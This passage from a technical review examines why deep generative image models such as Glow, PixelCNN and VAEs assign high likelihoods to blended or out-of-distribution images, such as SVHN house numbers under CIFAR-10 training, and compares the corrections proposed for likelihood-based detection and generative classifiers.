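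They called the result background-MNIST and made easier versions by blurring the photographs. A larger blur bandwidth removes more detail and brings the images closer to ordinary MNIST. The table gives the results for Glow, trained with the classification loss throughout.

| Dataset | Blur bandwidth | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No background | 99% | 1.10 |
| Background-MNIST | 5 | 99% | 1.67 |
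| Background-MNIST | 1 | 99% | 3.30 |
| Background-MNIST | 0 (no blur) | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | Not applicable | 84% | 3.53 |

Accuracy barely changes, while the number of bits needed to encode an image more than quadruples. The sharp backgrounds add thousands of bits per image. Background-MNIST without blur takes more bits per dimension than CIFAR-10, probably in part because its images are greyscale and so lack the redundancy of colour photographs, whose red, green and blue values help to predict each other.

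Fetaya and colleagues then repeated the interpolation experiment on the version without blur. On plain MNIST, the likelihood had dropped for blends of two digits. With photographs behind the digits, the blends had high likelihood, as they had on CIFAR-10. The digits, labels and type of model were the same, so the backgrounds must have caused the change.

### Variation unrelated to the class

Fetaya and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call class-unrelated entropy, the uncertainty that remains about an image once its class is known. For an MNIST digit, this is mainly uncertainty about the handwriting, while for a photograph of a cat it includes uncertainty about the pose, the position and the whole background.

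They say the label accounts for a large part of the uncertainty on MNIST and a small part on CIFAR-10. Taken strictly, that can't be right, because a label from ten classes removes at most 3.32 bits of uncertainty on any dataset. The useful comparison is how much uncertainty remains once the label is known, and the bits per dimension in the table support them on that point.

The two-class Gaussian calculation suggests how the leftover variation could produce high-scoring blends. Blends are unlikely only when the classes lie very far apart relative to the variation within them. Photographic backgrounds increase that variation, so the digits are fewer standard deviations apart. A distance of 10 standard deviations is ample for classification, but 78 are needed to make blends unlikely, so the distance can shrink a great deal before accuracy suffers. This matches the table, where accuracy stays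 near 99% as the likelihoods worsen.

The experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation, which is that a model could reject blended digits just for being grey, without having learned anything about digits. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so an equal blend of two digits contains large areas of grey that almost never occur in the training images. Adding photographs as backgrounds makes grey common and removes that clue. The blurred versions could separate the two explanations, because a heavily blurred background is full of grey but adds only 0.57 bits per dimension. If blends still scored low there, unpredictable detail would be the more likely cause, and if they scored high, the grey pixels would be. Fetaya and colleagues expected models to behave on heavily blurred backgrounds as they do on MNIST, but the interpolation result they present is for unblurred backgrounds.

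We can learn much less about low accuracy from this experiment. All of these models were trained with a classification loss that gave the label far more weight than likelihood training does, so 98% accuracy with sharp backgrounds shows only that Glow can separate the digits when the loss weights the label this heavily. To test an ordinary generative classifier, one would train on likelihood alone and see whether accuracy falls as the backgrounds get sharper. Glow trained this way reached 96.9% on plain MNIST. Variation unrelated to class could well lower that figure, but this experiment didn't measure that effect.

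With the same kind of training, Glow scored 98% on background-MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10, although background-MNIST had the worse likelihood per pixel value. This suggests that unpredictable backgrounds don't account for all of the errors on CIFAR-10. Recognising a cat in any pose is harder than reading a centred digit, even for a model whose training relies heavily on the labels.

Du and Mordatch's energy-based models provide a case in the other direction. The version without labels scored 0.70 on blends, better than Glow, but the class-conditional version classified only 49.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* points out that each class in the class-conditional version has its own unknown normalising constant, so its energies can't properly be compared between classes. This may partly explain the low accuracy. Still, the abilities to classify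 and to reject blends evidently don't have to improve together.

### Detecting adversarial examples

Fetaya and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples can be detected by their low likelihood, as many people had hoped. In a fair test, the attacker must know about the detector and try to fool it along with the classifier. Under these conditions, their Glow models withstood strong attacks on MNIST, but detection failed completely on CIFAR-10.

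The interpolation results help to explain the difference. The boundary attack gradually changes an image while keeping it misclassified. If the image must also stay above the likelihood threshold, the attack needs an unbroken path of images that meet both conditions. Such paths hardly exist on MNIST, because the likelihood drops between digits, and the attack failed completely. On CIFAR-10, the likelihood stays high even along a straight line between two photographs, and the attack was very successful. Fetaya and colleagues add that another attack sometimes succeeded on MNIST because it was allowed to pass through regions of low likelihood.

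Glow's measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. Against the widely used Carlini–Wagner attack, it was similar to what Li and colleagues had reported for VAE-based classifiers on airplanes and frogs. But the boundary attack broke Glow on CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues had not tried it. It is unknown whether that attack would also have broken their VAEs, though the similarity is a reason to doubt their result.

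Assigning high likelihoods to blended images is probably only part of the problem. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* describes a CIFAR-10 model that gives blends of two photographs lower likelihoods than the photographs themselves, yet attackers could still fool it every time.

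## Likelihoods measured on images from other datasets

Most models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN than to CIFAR-10 photographs. House numbers look nothing like frogs or trucks, so they should be easier to reject than the double exposures that Glow failed to reject, which were made from CIFAR-10 photographs.

### The reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a fairly small Glow model on one dataset at a time and measured its likelihoods on test images from that dataset and from another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood.

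| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Test images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. A few outliers can't explain it, because the whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods lies higher. Glow trained on celebrity faces also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to faces. Glow trained on ImageNet assigned much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10.

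A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than SVHN images, as it should. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, measured both directions with another flow, ResFlow. Trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, it had an AUROC of 0.026, which means that a random SVHN image had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 97% of the time. Trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.997, so a good result in one direction is little evidence of a good result in the other.

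Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple causes. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. When they split Glow's log-likelihood into its two terms, SVHN scored slightly lower on the latent term, log p(z), and much higher on the Jacobian term. The Jacobian term therefore seemed responsible, but SVHN still had the higher likelihood in a version of Glow they built to make that term the same for every image.

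Autoregressive models show the same reversal. Nalisnick and colleagues found it in a PixelCNN, and *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 for both PixelCNN++ and Glow.

### The reversal in VAEs

Nalisnick and colleagues tested a VAE with a convolutional decoder that predicted a probability for each brightness level. This VAE also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images.

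Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*. Their VAE had an AUROC of 0.081 on SVHN, almost the same as the flow and the autoregressive model. They estimated the likelihood by importance sampling, so a loose ELBO is an unlikely explanation. The VAE scored 0.000 on MNIST, 0.038 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.428 on celebrity faces, but it separated random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly.

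Choi and colleagues also found that VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 reconstruct SVHN images well. A VAE must pass the image through a short code, so good reconstructions show that its decoder can produce kinds of images that were absent from its training data. A flow's reconstructions would not show this, because its steps are invertible and it reproduces any image. If a decoder trained on one class can also reconstruct images of other classes well, ABS loses the difference in pixel error that its labels and robustness depend on.

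### Does SVHN's lower variance explain it?

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. They approximate the model's log-likelihood by a quadratic function around a point x₀ and average it over each dataset. If both datasets have x₀ as their mean, the first-order terms vanish, which leaves

average log p on SVHN − average log p on CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood at x₀, each Σ is a dataset's covariance matrix, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Where the log-likelihood curves downwards, a dataset with less spread around the mean stays closer to the peak and gets higher likelihoods.

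For the Glow with a constant Jacobian term, H has a simple form. Treating pixels as uncorrelated, they obtain

(1/2σ²) × (12.3 a₁² + 6.5 a₂² + 14.5 a₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian and a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend on the network's weights for the three colour channels. The numbers are the differences in variance between the datasets, summed over the pixels of each channel. In the first channel, for example, CIFAR-10 has 61.9 and SVHN has 49.6. Since the weights appear only as squares, the result can't be negative, whatever the network has learned. This agrees with the failure of both ensembles and early stopping. It also correctly predicts that reducing an image's contrast raises its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues summed it up by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

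Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, objected that this treats each pixel separately. A ball in the hole of a doughnut has the same centre as the doughnut and a smaller spread, but the two don't overlap. They fitted a single Gaussian to CIFAR-10 with a full covariance matrix, which accounts for correlations between pixels. Its average log-likelihood was about 5,060 on CIFAR-10 test images and −199,300 on SVHN, and it separated the datasets perfectly. The quadratic approximation is exact for a Gaussian, so along some combinations of pixels, SVHN images must lie much further from the CIFAR-10 mean than CIFAR-10 images do, even though their individual pixels vary less.

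Two masked autoregressive flows, which used fully connected layers instead of convolutions, also reached an AUROC of 1.0. The reversal therefore depends on the model, not only on the two datasets, and a better fit can make it worse. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the larger flow had the higher likelihood but a lower AUROC, 0.735 compared with 0.918.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) tested the variance explanation by adding faint noise to SVHN. The noise typically changed each value by less than two brightness levels and raised the pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, compared with 0.06262 for CIFAR-10. This closes about 0.3% of the difference in variance, so the formula predicts almost no effect on likelihood, but the noisy SVHN images fell below CIFAR-10 in likelihood.

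That rules out an explanation based on the variance of individual pixels. Lu and colleagues also reject the quadratic approximation altogether, which the experiment doesn't quite justify. Neighbouring pixels in photographs nearly match, so a good model's log-likelihood falls steeply when they differ. Independent noise makes every pair of neighbours differ a little. The full matrix H includes this steepness, which the simplified formula leaves out.

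### Image complexity

Serrà and colleagues used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to compare the likelihoods of images from many datasets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by three greyscale datasets with large black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest. The simpler the images looked, the higher their likelihoods were.

They then varied the images' complexity directly. Starting from random noise, they averaged the pixels in blocks of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and so on, up to a single block covering the whole image, and enlarged the results to the original size. Likelihood rose steadily with block size. PixelCNN++ gave similar results. Since only the block size differed, this is good evidence that simplicity itself raises the likelihood.

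Serrà and colleagues measured the complexity of ordinary images by their losslessly compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was below −0.9. A standard image compressor, with no training on CIFAR-10, would therefore rank the images in almost the same order as the trained models do.

Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood:

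S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

with both terms in bits per dimension. A high score marks an image as unfamiliar. Suppose a photograph takes 3.4 bits per dimension under the model and 4.6 in the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.0. The house number has the higher likelihood, but the model improves on the compressor by only 0.6 bits, compared with 1.2 for the photograph, so the score correctly picks out the house number. One can also read S as a likelihood ratio, with the compressor serving as a general model of all images.

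On SVHN, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for Glow and to 0.929 for PixelCNN++. It helped much less when the unfamiliar images were about as complex as CIFAR-10, because it removes the effect of complexity without making the likelihood more sensitive to what the images show. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes, the AUROC for PixelCNN++ rose only from 0.526 to 0.535.

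The effect extends to diffusion models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects the ELBO terms from low noise levels, where the model has to account for fine detail.

### Background pixels

Jie Ren and colleagues proposed a related explanation in 2019. As Serrà and colleagues describe it, the misleading likelihoods come from background statistics, such as the number of black pixels around a digit. The remedy is to train a second model on images with randomly altered pixels, which should learn the background but not the object, and subtract its log-likelihood from the first model's.

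The results on colour images are mixed. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) describes the method as a considerable improvement on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Choi and colleagues found that it scored 0.479 with Glow and only 0.050 with their VAE, worse than the VAE's likelihood alone. It was also sensitive to brightness. When they tested a CIFAR-10-trained VAE on celebrity faces, the method's AUROC was 0.010 with the faces at a fifth of their normal brightness and 0.870 with the faces 1.8 times as bright as normal. Background pixels clearly matter on MNIST-like images, but this way of removing their influence is unreliable on photographs.

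### What the models learn from their training images

If simple images score high because the training set contains many of them, removing them should lower their scores. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by likelihood and trained new models on only the lowest 10%, which were cluttered and heavily textured. They then measured the rank correlation between the old and new models' orderings of the test images, where 1 means identical orderings. The correlation was 1.00 for Glow. For PixelCNN++, it was at least 0.91 at both points in training that they checked.

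When trained on only the single least likely image, Glow still ranked images similarly, with a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original ranking. For iGPT, an autoregressive transformer, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.96. Both models assigned higher likelihoods to simple images, although their only training image was complex. PixelCNN++ was an exception, with a correlation of 0.13. It seemed to rank images by their similarity to the training image.

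The ranking from an untrained Glow already had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking from the trained one, while the correlations for iGPT and PixelCNN++ started near zero. Glow's preference therefore comes partly from its architecture and grows stronger with training, while the other two models acquire theirs through training. Lu and colleagues didn't include a VAE.

These results fit the argument Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson made in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) that flows mainly learn correlations between nearby pixels, which hold in almost any image. A model that predicts each pixel from its neighbours will predict a smooth house number well, even if it has never seen one. They studied flows built from coupling layers, which use one part of the image to transform the rest. Kim and Yoon note that they proposed changing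 which pixels go into each part. Just and Ghosal's fully connected flows, which showed no reversal on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, also suggest that architecture matters. But coupling layers can't be the whole explanation, because PixelCNN and VAEs have none.

### High density without much probability

A model may almost never produce the images to which it gives the highest density, as in the earlier example of the midpoint between two Gaussian samples. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that a model's samples come from its typical set, which may not include the points of highest density.

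Their test therefore checks whether an image's likelihood is close to the usual value for the training data, so it can reject images for being too likely. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed, but Serrà and colleagues point out that it needs a batch of images from the same source. Kim and Yoon compared scores that work on single images, using ResFlow for all of them. The table gives the AUROC.

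| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces | MNIST against Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.979 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.341 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.087 |

Every correction solves much of the SVHN problem, but each one falls below chance or barely beats it on another pair of datasets. Typicality can't separate faces from CIFAR-10 images, because faces have likelihoods close to those of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The complexity correction and the likelihood ratio both fail on MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, where plain likelihood works well.

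An image can also be atypical in ways that the likelihood doesn't show. A Gaussian latent density depends only on a code's distance from the centre, so a code with an obvious pattern may score the same as pure noise. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) report in *The Signal in the Noise* that continuous normalizing flows map unfamiliar images to codes with this kind of unusual structure. Their detector tests for that structure directly and, by their account, avoids the bias towards simple images.

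Hamidreza Kamkari and colleagues gave a geometric version of the argument in 2024. If a certain kind of image varies freely in only some directions and is confined to a very thin range in the others, its density can be enormous while its total probability remains tiny. For example, if two regions hold the same probability but one is ten times thinner in 1,000 of the 3,072 directions, the thinner region's density is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times higher. The number of directions in which an image can vary freely is called its local intrinsic dimension, and it is lower for simple images. Kamkari and colleagues therefore combine the likelihood with an estimate of this dimension and reject images with a high likelihood but a low dimension.

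### Entropy and estimation error

Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem (2022) expressed the role of complexity as an exact identity, which Kim and Yoon use as their starting point. Let P be the distribution of the training images, Q that of the unfamiliar images and M the model. Then

average log M on P − average log M on Q = KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

where H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the images are. SVHN has a much lower entropy than CIFAR-10, so H(Q) − H(P) is strongly negative. The reversal occurs unless KL(Q ‖ M), the mismatch between the model and the house numbers, is large enough to make up for it.

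The Glow results of Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two effects. Glow trained on SVHN uses 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, and Glow trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.389 on the same images. Training on CIFAR-10 instead of SVHN therefore adds only 0.332 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 model uses 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, so the difference in predictability between the datasets is about 3.464 − 2.057 = 1.407 bits, over four times as large.

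Kim and Yoon tested this explanation by adding noise to SVHN images to raise their entropy. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or celebrity faces, the AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, or two to three brightness levels. The experiment supports the entropy explanation but doesn't isolate the entropy term, because adding noise also changes KL(Q ‖ M). Adding noise also doesn't solve the detection problem by itself, because there is no way to tell in advance which images to add it to.

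The proposed method adds more noise to images that look less like the training data according to a pretrained ResNet-152. This raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992. But the network's similarity score alone achieved 0.995, and replacing each image with noise of the strength chosen for it gave 0.994. The flow's likelihood responds to the amount of noise, while the pretrained network provides the information about what the image shows.

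Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath (2021) blame estimation error instead. House numbers essentially never occur among CIFAR-10 photographs, so a perfect model would give them a density of practically zero. KL(Q ‖ M) in the identity would then be infinite, and no reversal could occur. Just and Ghosal provide some support for the claim that the datasets don't overlap. They found that a network with only three hidden units could tell the two apart, with 99.1% accuracy on SVHN images and 95.6% on CIFAR-10 images.

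The two explanations are compatible because entropy determines how large an estimation error is needed to cause the reversal. Suppose a model that is excellent on CIFAR-10 also assigns a small share w of its probability to SVHN, distributed as in the SVHN-trained Glow. With the bits per dimension above, house numbers and photographs have equal average likelihoods when w is about 10⁻¹³⁰⁰, and house numbers have the higher average when w is larger. A model with w just above this threshold would never generate a house number in practice, and the drop in likelihood on its training images would be too small to measure. This is misestimation in the strict sense, but no realistic amount of training data could correct it.

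### Does a better density model solve the problem?

Le Lan and Dinh argue that an invertible change of representation can reorder densities, so even a perfect density model might not reliably detect unfamiliar images. Some experiments support the claim that the representation matters. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) applied a diffusion model to the features of a pretrained encoder instead of to pixels, and the likelihoods detected unfamiliar images about as well as leading methods. This is a larger change than the invertible ones Le Lan and Dinh consider, because an encoder discards information, including much of the fine detail that dominates pixel likelihoods.

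*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows that a more accurate model of the data can be a worse detector. In one example, familiar data follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data has an AUROC of about 0.86, while a badly wrong model, centred far to the left, reaches 0.92 because it ranks points from left to right. In another example, which fitted one Gaussian to each class of a real dataset, detection improved steadily as the covariance was deliberately made less accurate.

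*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows detect out-of-distribution images as well as fully trained ones, and usually better. This is consistent with the finding that early stopping fails on SVHN, since a partly trained model can be a better detector overall and still show a reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Together with the results from Just and Ghosal's larger flow, this makes it unlikely that simply raising the likelihood on CIFAR-10 will produce a reliable detector.

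The explanation based on the variance of individual pixels has fared worst of the competing explanations. The newer experiments support the view that models mostly score how predictable an image's local detail is, which connects complexity, local correlations and entropy. They don't yet explain why training on a single complex image is enough to create this preference, a question Lu and colleagues also leave unanswered.

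### Scores designed for VAEs

Likelihood regret, which Zhisheng Xiao, Qing Yan and Yali Amit introduced in 2020, is a correction available for VAEs but not for flows. It measures how much the likelihood estimate rises when one optimises the distribution of codes for a single test image. The encoder should already do well on familiar images, so they gain little, while unfamiliar images gain more. The score is thus close to the amortisation gap, which here helps distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

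Choi and colleagues compared it with their own score, ROSE. ROSE uses a single backward pass to estimate how much the trained network's parameters would have to change to accommodate the test image. The table gives the AUROC for VAEs trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a set of photographs of rooms and other scenes.

| Score | SVHN | Celebrity faces | LSUN | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.081 | 0.428 | 0.595 | 1.000 |
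| Likelihood regret | 0.953 | 0.682 | 0.513 | 0.997 |
| ROSE | 0.907 | 0.778 | 0.526 | 1.000 |
| Complexity correction (PNG) | 0.910 | 0.588 | 0.660 | 0.172 |
| Complexity correction (JPEG2000) | 0.942 | 0.303 | 0.322 | 0.115 |

Likelihood regret does best on SVHN but is barely better than chance on LSUN. The complexity corrections fail on random noise, which plain likelihood detects perfectly. A high AUROC on SVHN alone is therefore weak evidence that a detector works. Likelihood regret is also slow, processing about 2.5 images per second compared with 110 for ROSE.

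Likelihood regret would be difficult to apply to ABS. ABS already optimises the code for every test image, so it would have to bring back the encoder at test time to provide a baseline for comparison.

Jakob Havtorn and colleagues (2021) used hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of codes, with the lower layers describing fine detail and the upper ones larger structure. They argue that unfamiliar images get high likelihoods because their fine detail is familiar. Their detector compares the ordinary likelihood bound with one that takes the lower codes from the prior instead of the encoder, so that an image has to look familiar at the upper levels too.

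Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, changed the prior instead. A standard Gaussian prior has a single peak, but a dataset of distinct classes has several clusters, so they used a prior with one peak per cluster. They placed the peaks far apart and assigned each training image to a peak in advance. With two peaks, a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST trousers and sneakers gave MNIST digits lower likelihoods than the clothing images.

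Even a single CIFAR-10 class was too varied for this method, so Kamoi and Kobayashi split each of two classes into four clusters of similar images and trained on one cluster from each. With this small, selected training set, the two-peaked prior lowered the VAE's likelihoods for SVHN but had only a limited effect on Glow. Kamoi and Kobayashi compared histograms rather than AUROC values, so one can't rank their method against the scores in the table.

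### SVHN's mismatched training and test sets

Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that SVHN's official training and test sets follow different distributions, which complicates these measurements. They compared random subsets of 10,000 images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a pretrained network.

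| Dataset | FID between two training subsets | FID between training and test subsets |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.31 | 16.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.20 | 5.21 |
| SVHN, mixed and split again | 3.33 | 3.33 |

SVHN's training and test sets clearly don't match, unlike those of CIFAR-10. The SVHN test images seem to be mostly easy examples of what the training set contains. A VAE and a diffusion model trained on SVHN both gave the test images higher likelihoods than the training images. After Xiao and colleagues pooled all the images and split them again at random, the training images had slightly higher likelihoods than the test images, as expected.

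The mismatch hardly affects classification, which may be why it went unnoticed for so long. But it means a model can overfit and still get a good likelihood on the official test set. Studies of the reversal normally use the test images, so SVHN looks somewhat more predictable in them than it really is. The 2.057 bits per dimension of the SVHN-trained Glow is probably too low for the same reason. The mismatch can't be the main cause of the reversal, though, because the reversal also appears between Fashion-MNIST and MNIST.

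### Consequences for labels and for rejection

To see how this affects a generative classifier, write its log-likelihood for each class as

log p(x|y) = g(x) + s_y(x)

where g(x) is the part that all classes share, such as the effect of complexity, and s_y(x) is specific to class y. The shared part cancels from the choice of label but counts in full towards a threshold on the likelihood. Between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the average log-likelihood under Glow differs by about 2,290 nats, while a gap of 13.8 nats between classes is enough for a nearly certain label. A shared factor can therefore ruin rejection without changing a single label.

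In the class-conditional Glow of Fetaya and colleagues, the Jacobian term is the same for every class. Lu and colleagues found that in an ordinary Glow, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the Jacobian term and 0.588 with the latent term. If the class-conditional version behaves similarly, the term that largely determines an image's likelihood has no effect on its predicted label.

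Like Chauhan and colleagues' correction, subtracting an image's compressed size can change whether a classifier rejects the image but not which label it assigns.

Separate VAEs share less, so complexity may raise the likelihood by a different amount in each class. If VAE likelihoods are on a similar scale to Glow's, about 7,400 nats per photograph, a 1% difference between two classes would be 74 nats, more than enough to change a label. Rankings agreed closely in Lu and colleagues' retraining experiments, which suggests that the models would share much of the effect, but two models can rank images identically and still differ by 1% in scale. These studies did not test whether this contributes to the low accuracy of ABS.

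ABS also spreads its confidence evenly across classes when none explains an image well, but a simple house number may not trigger this safeguard. If several decoders reconstruct the image with little error, their scores are high, and ABS reports a confident label if one scores clearly higher than the rest.

Most of the models in these studies were trained without labels, so they estimate p(x) rather than p(x|y). With ten equally common classes, p(x) is the average of the ten class-conditional likelihoods, so the highest class-conditional log-likelihood is at least log p(x) and exceeds it by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. If a class-conditional model has a reversal of thousands of nats in log p(x), its highest class-conditional log-likelihood must have nearly the same reversal. This doesn't establish whether ten separately trained VAEs have such a reversal.

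The closest evidence is from Kamoi and Kobayashi, who also trained VAEs on a single Fashion-MNIST class. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits, and higher values mean better rejection.

| Training images | Prior | Negative log-likelihood of MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers | One peak | 1,648 |
| Trousers only | One peak | 1,977 |
| Sneakers only | One peak | 1,578 |
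| Trousers and sneakers | Two peaks | 2,822 |

Compared with the VAE trained on all classes, a VAE trained only on trousers gave the digits somewhat lower likelihoods, and one trained only on sneakers gave them slightly higher likelihoods. Neither came close to the VAE with two separated peaks. Training one VAE per class, as ABS does, therefore doesn't remove the problem even on simple greyscale clothing, where images within a class are far more alike than those within a CIFAR-10 class.

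## Experiments that modify the variational autoencoder classifier

A VAE trained on a single class can still give high likelihoods to images outside that class. One way to find out why is to change one part of the classifier and see which failures go away. For example, if a different error measure raises accuracy while everything else stays the same, the old measure was part of the problem. But researchers have often changed several parts at once, and the largest gains on CIFAR-10 came when they used networks already trained to classify.

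### Decoders that redraw other classes

Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019), in *OCGAN*, trained an autoencoder only on handwritten 8s. (An autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, like a VAE, but doesn't estimate probabilities.) The trained autoencoder also reproduced 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s well, because codes between those of the training images could represent other digits. When Perera and colleagues moved gradually from the code of one 8 to the code of another, some of the codes along the way decoded to something like a 1. This could happen because the decoder had been trained only on the codes of actual 8s.

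In the Berkeley thesis *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, An Ju calls this problem out-of-domain reconstruction and attributes it to overpowered generators. It weakens the protection of ABS, which depends on how much d exceeds r, where d is the distance from an image to the closest image a wrong class's decoder can produce, and r is the distance to its reconstruction by the correct class. Suppose the image is a 1 and the decoder for 8s can draw a passable 1, so that d falls from 5 to 3.2 while r stays at 3. The protected distance, (d − r)/2, then shrinks from 1 to 0.1. If d falls below r, ABS mislabels the image even without an attack, unless the penalty on the codes makes up the difference.

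That penalty is unlikely to help much here. It equals half the squared length of the code, which averages 4 nats for eight numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian. For the midpoint between two such codes it averages 2 nats, so codes between two 8s tend to have a lower penalty than the codes of the 8s themselves. ABS also searches thousands of codes for one that reproduces the image, and if the decoder can produce a 1, this search has a good chance of finding a code that does.

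ABS still classifies 99% of MNIST digits correctly, probably because a code of eight numbers can represent few images outside a decoder's class, and because the decoder for 1s reconstructs a 1 more accurately than the other decoders do. Perera and colleagues chose their code length by how well the autoencoder reconstructed new images of its own class, which favours longer codes.

The problem gets worse as a class becomes more complicated. Perera and colleagues list results for plain VAEs that were each trained on a single digit and then tested on separating it from the other nine. The AUROC was 0.999 for 1s and 0.997 for 0s, but 0.923 for 8s. A decoder that can reconstruct every sort of 8 has learned loops and strokes that other digits share. By the same reasoning, a decoder that can reconstruct cats in any pose, against any background, should also be able to reconstruct many images that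 aren't of cats.

### Training the codes in between

A shorter code would make images from other classes harder to reconstruct, but it would also lose detail from the right class, as Perera and colleagues point out. *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* (2020) describes the opposite fault, an autoencoder that reconstructs its own class as badly as everything else and so also can't tell the classes apart. In terms of ABS, a fix has to raise d more than r.

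OCGAN keeps the long code and trains the decoder on the codes that ordinary training skips. It limits every number in the code to between −1 and 1, so all the codes lie in a cube. A small network learns to distinguish the codes of real 8s from random points in the cube, while the encoder learns to fool it. This spreads the codes of 8s over the whole cube, leaving fewer empty regions. Another network compares real 8s with images decoded from random points, and the decoder learns to fool this network, so a random point should also decode to an 8.

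Random latent points can still miss regions that decode to images unlike the training class. OCGAN therefore includes a classifier that scores how much a decoded image resembles that class, and takes five gradient steps from each random point towards images with low scores. The decoder then trains on the resulting points. After this training, a model trained on 8s reconstructs a 1 as something like an 8, which gives the 1 a large pixel error.

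Perera and colleagues added these parts one after another on MNIST:

| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 0.957 |
| Codes spread over the cube | 0.959 |
| Random codes also trained to give realistic digits | 0.971 |
| Search for bad codes added | 0.975 |

The chance of ranking a wrong digit above a right one falls from 4.3% to 2.5%, and two thirds of that improvement comes from training the model to produce realistic digits from random codes. This is fairly direct evidence that stray codes cause some of the errors on MNIST.

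### The same repair on CIFAR-10

Chauhan and colleagues tested their airplane VAE only on images from other datasets. Perera and colleagues report a harder test, in which a model trained on one CIFAR-10 class must distinguish that class from the other nine. The table gives the AUROC.

| Class | VAE | OCGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.700 | 0.757 |
| Automobile | 0.386 | 0.531 |
| Bird | 0.679 | 0.640 |
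| Cat | 0.535 | 0.620 |
| Deer | 0.748 | 0.723 |
| Dog | 0.523 | 0.620 |
| Frog | 0.687 | 0.723 |
| Horse | 0.493 | 0.575 |
| Ship | 0.696 | 0.820 |
| Truck | 0.386 | 0.554 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.657 |

The VAE averages 0.970 on MNIST and 0.583 here. Kernel density estimation, which has no decoder and scores an image by how close it lies to the training images, reaches 0.610.

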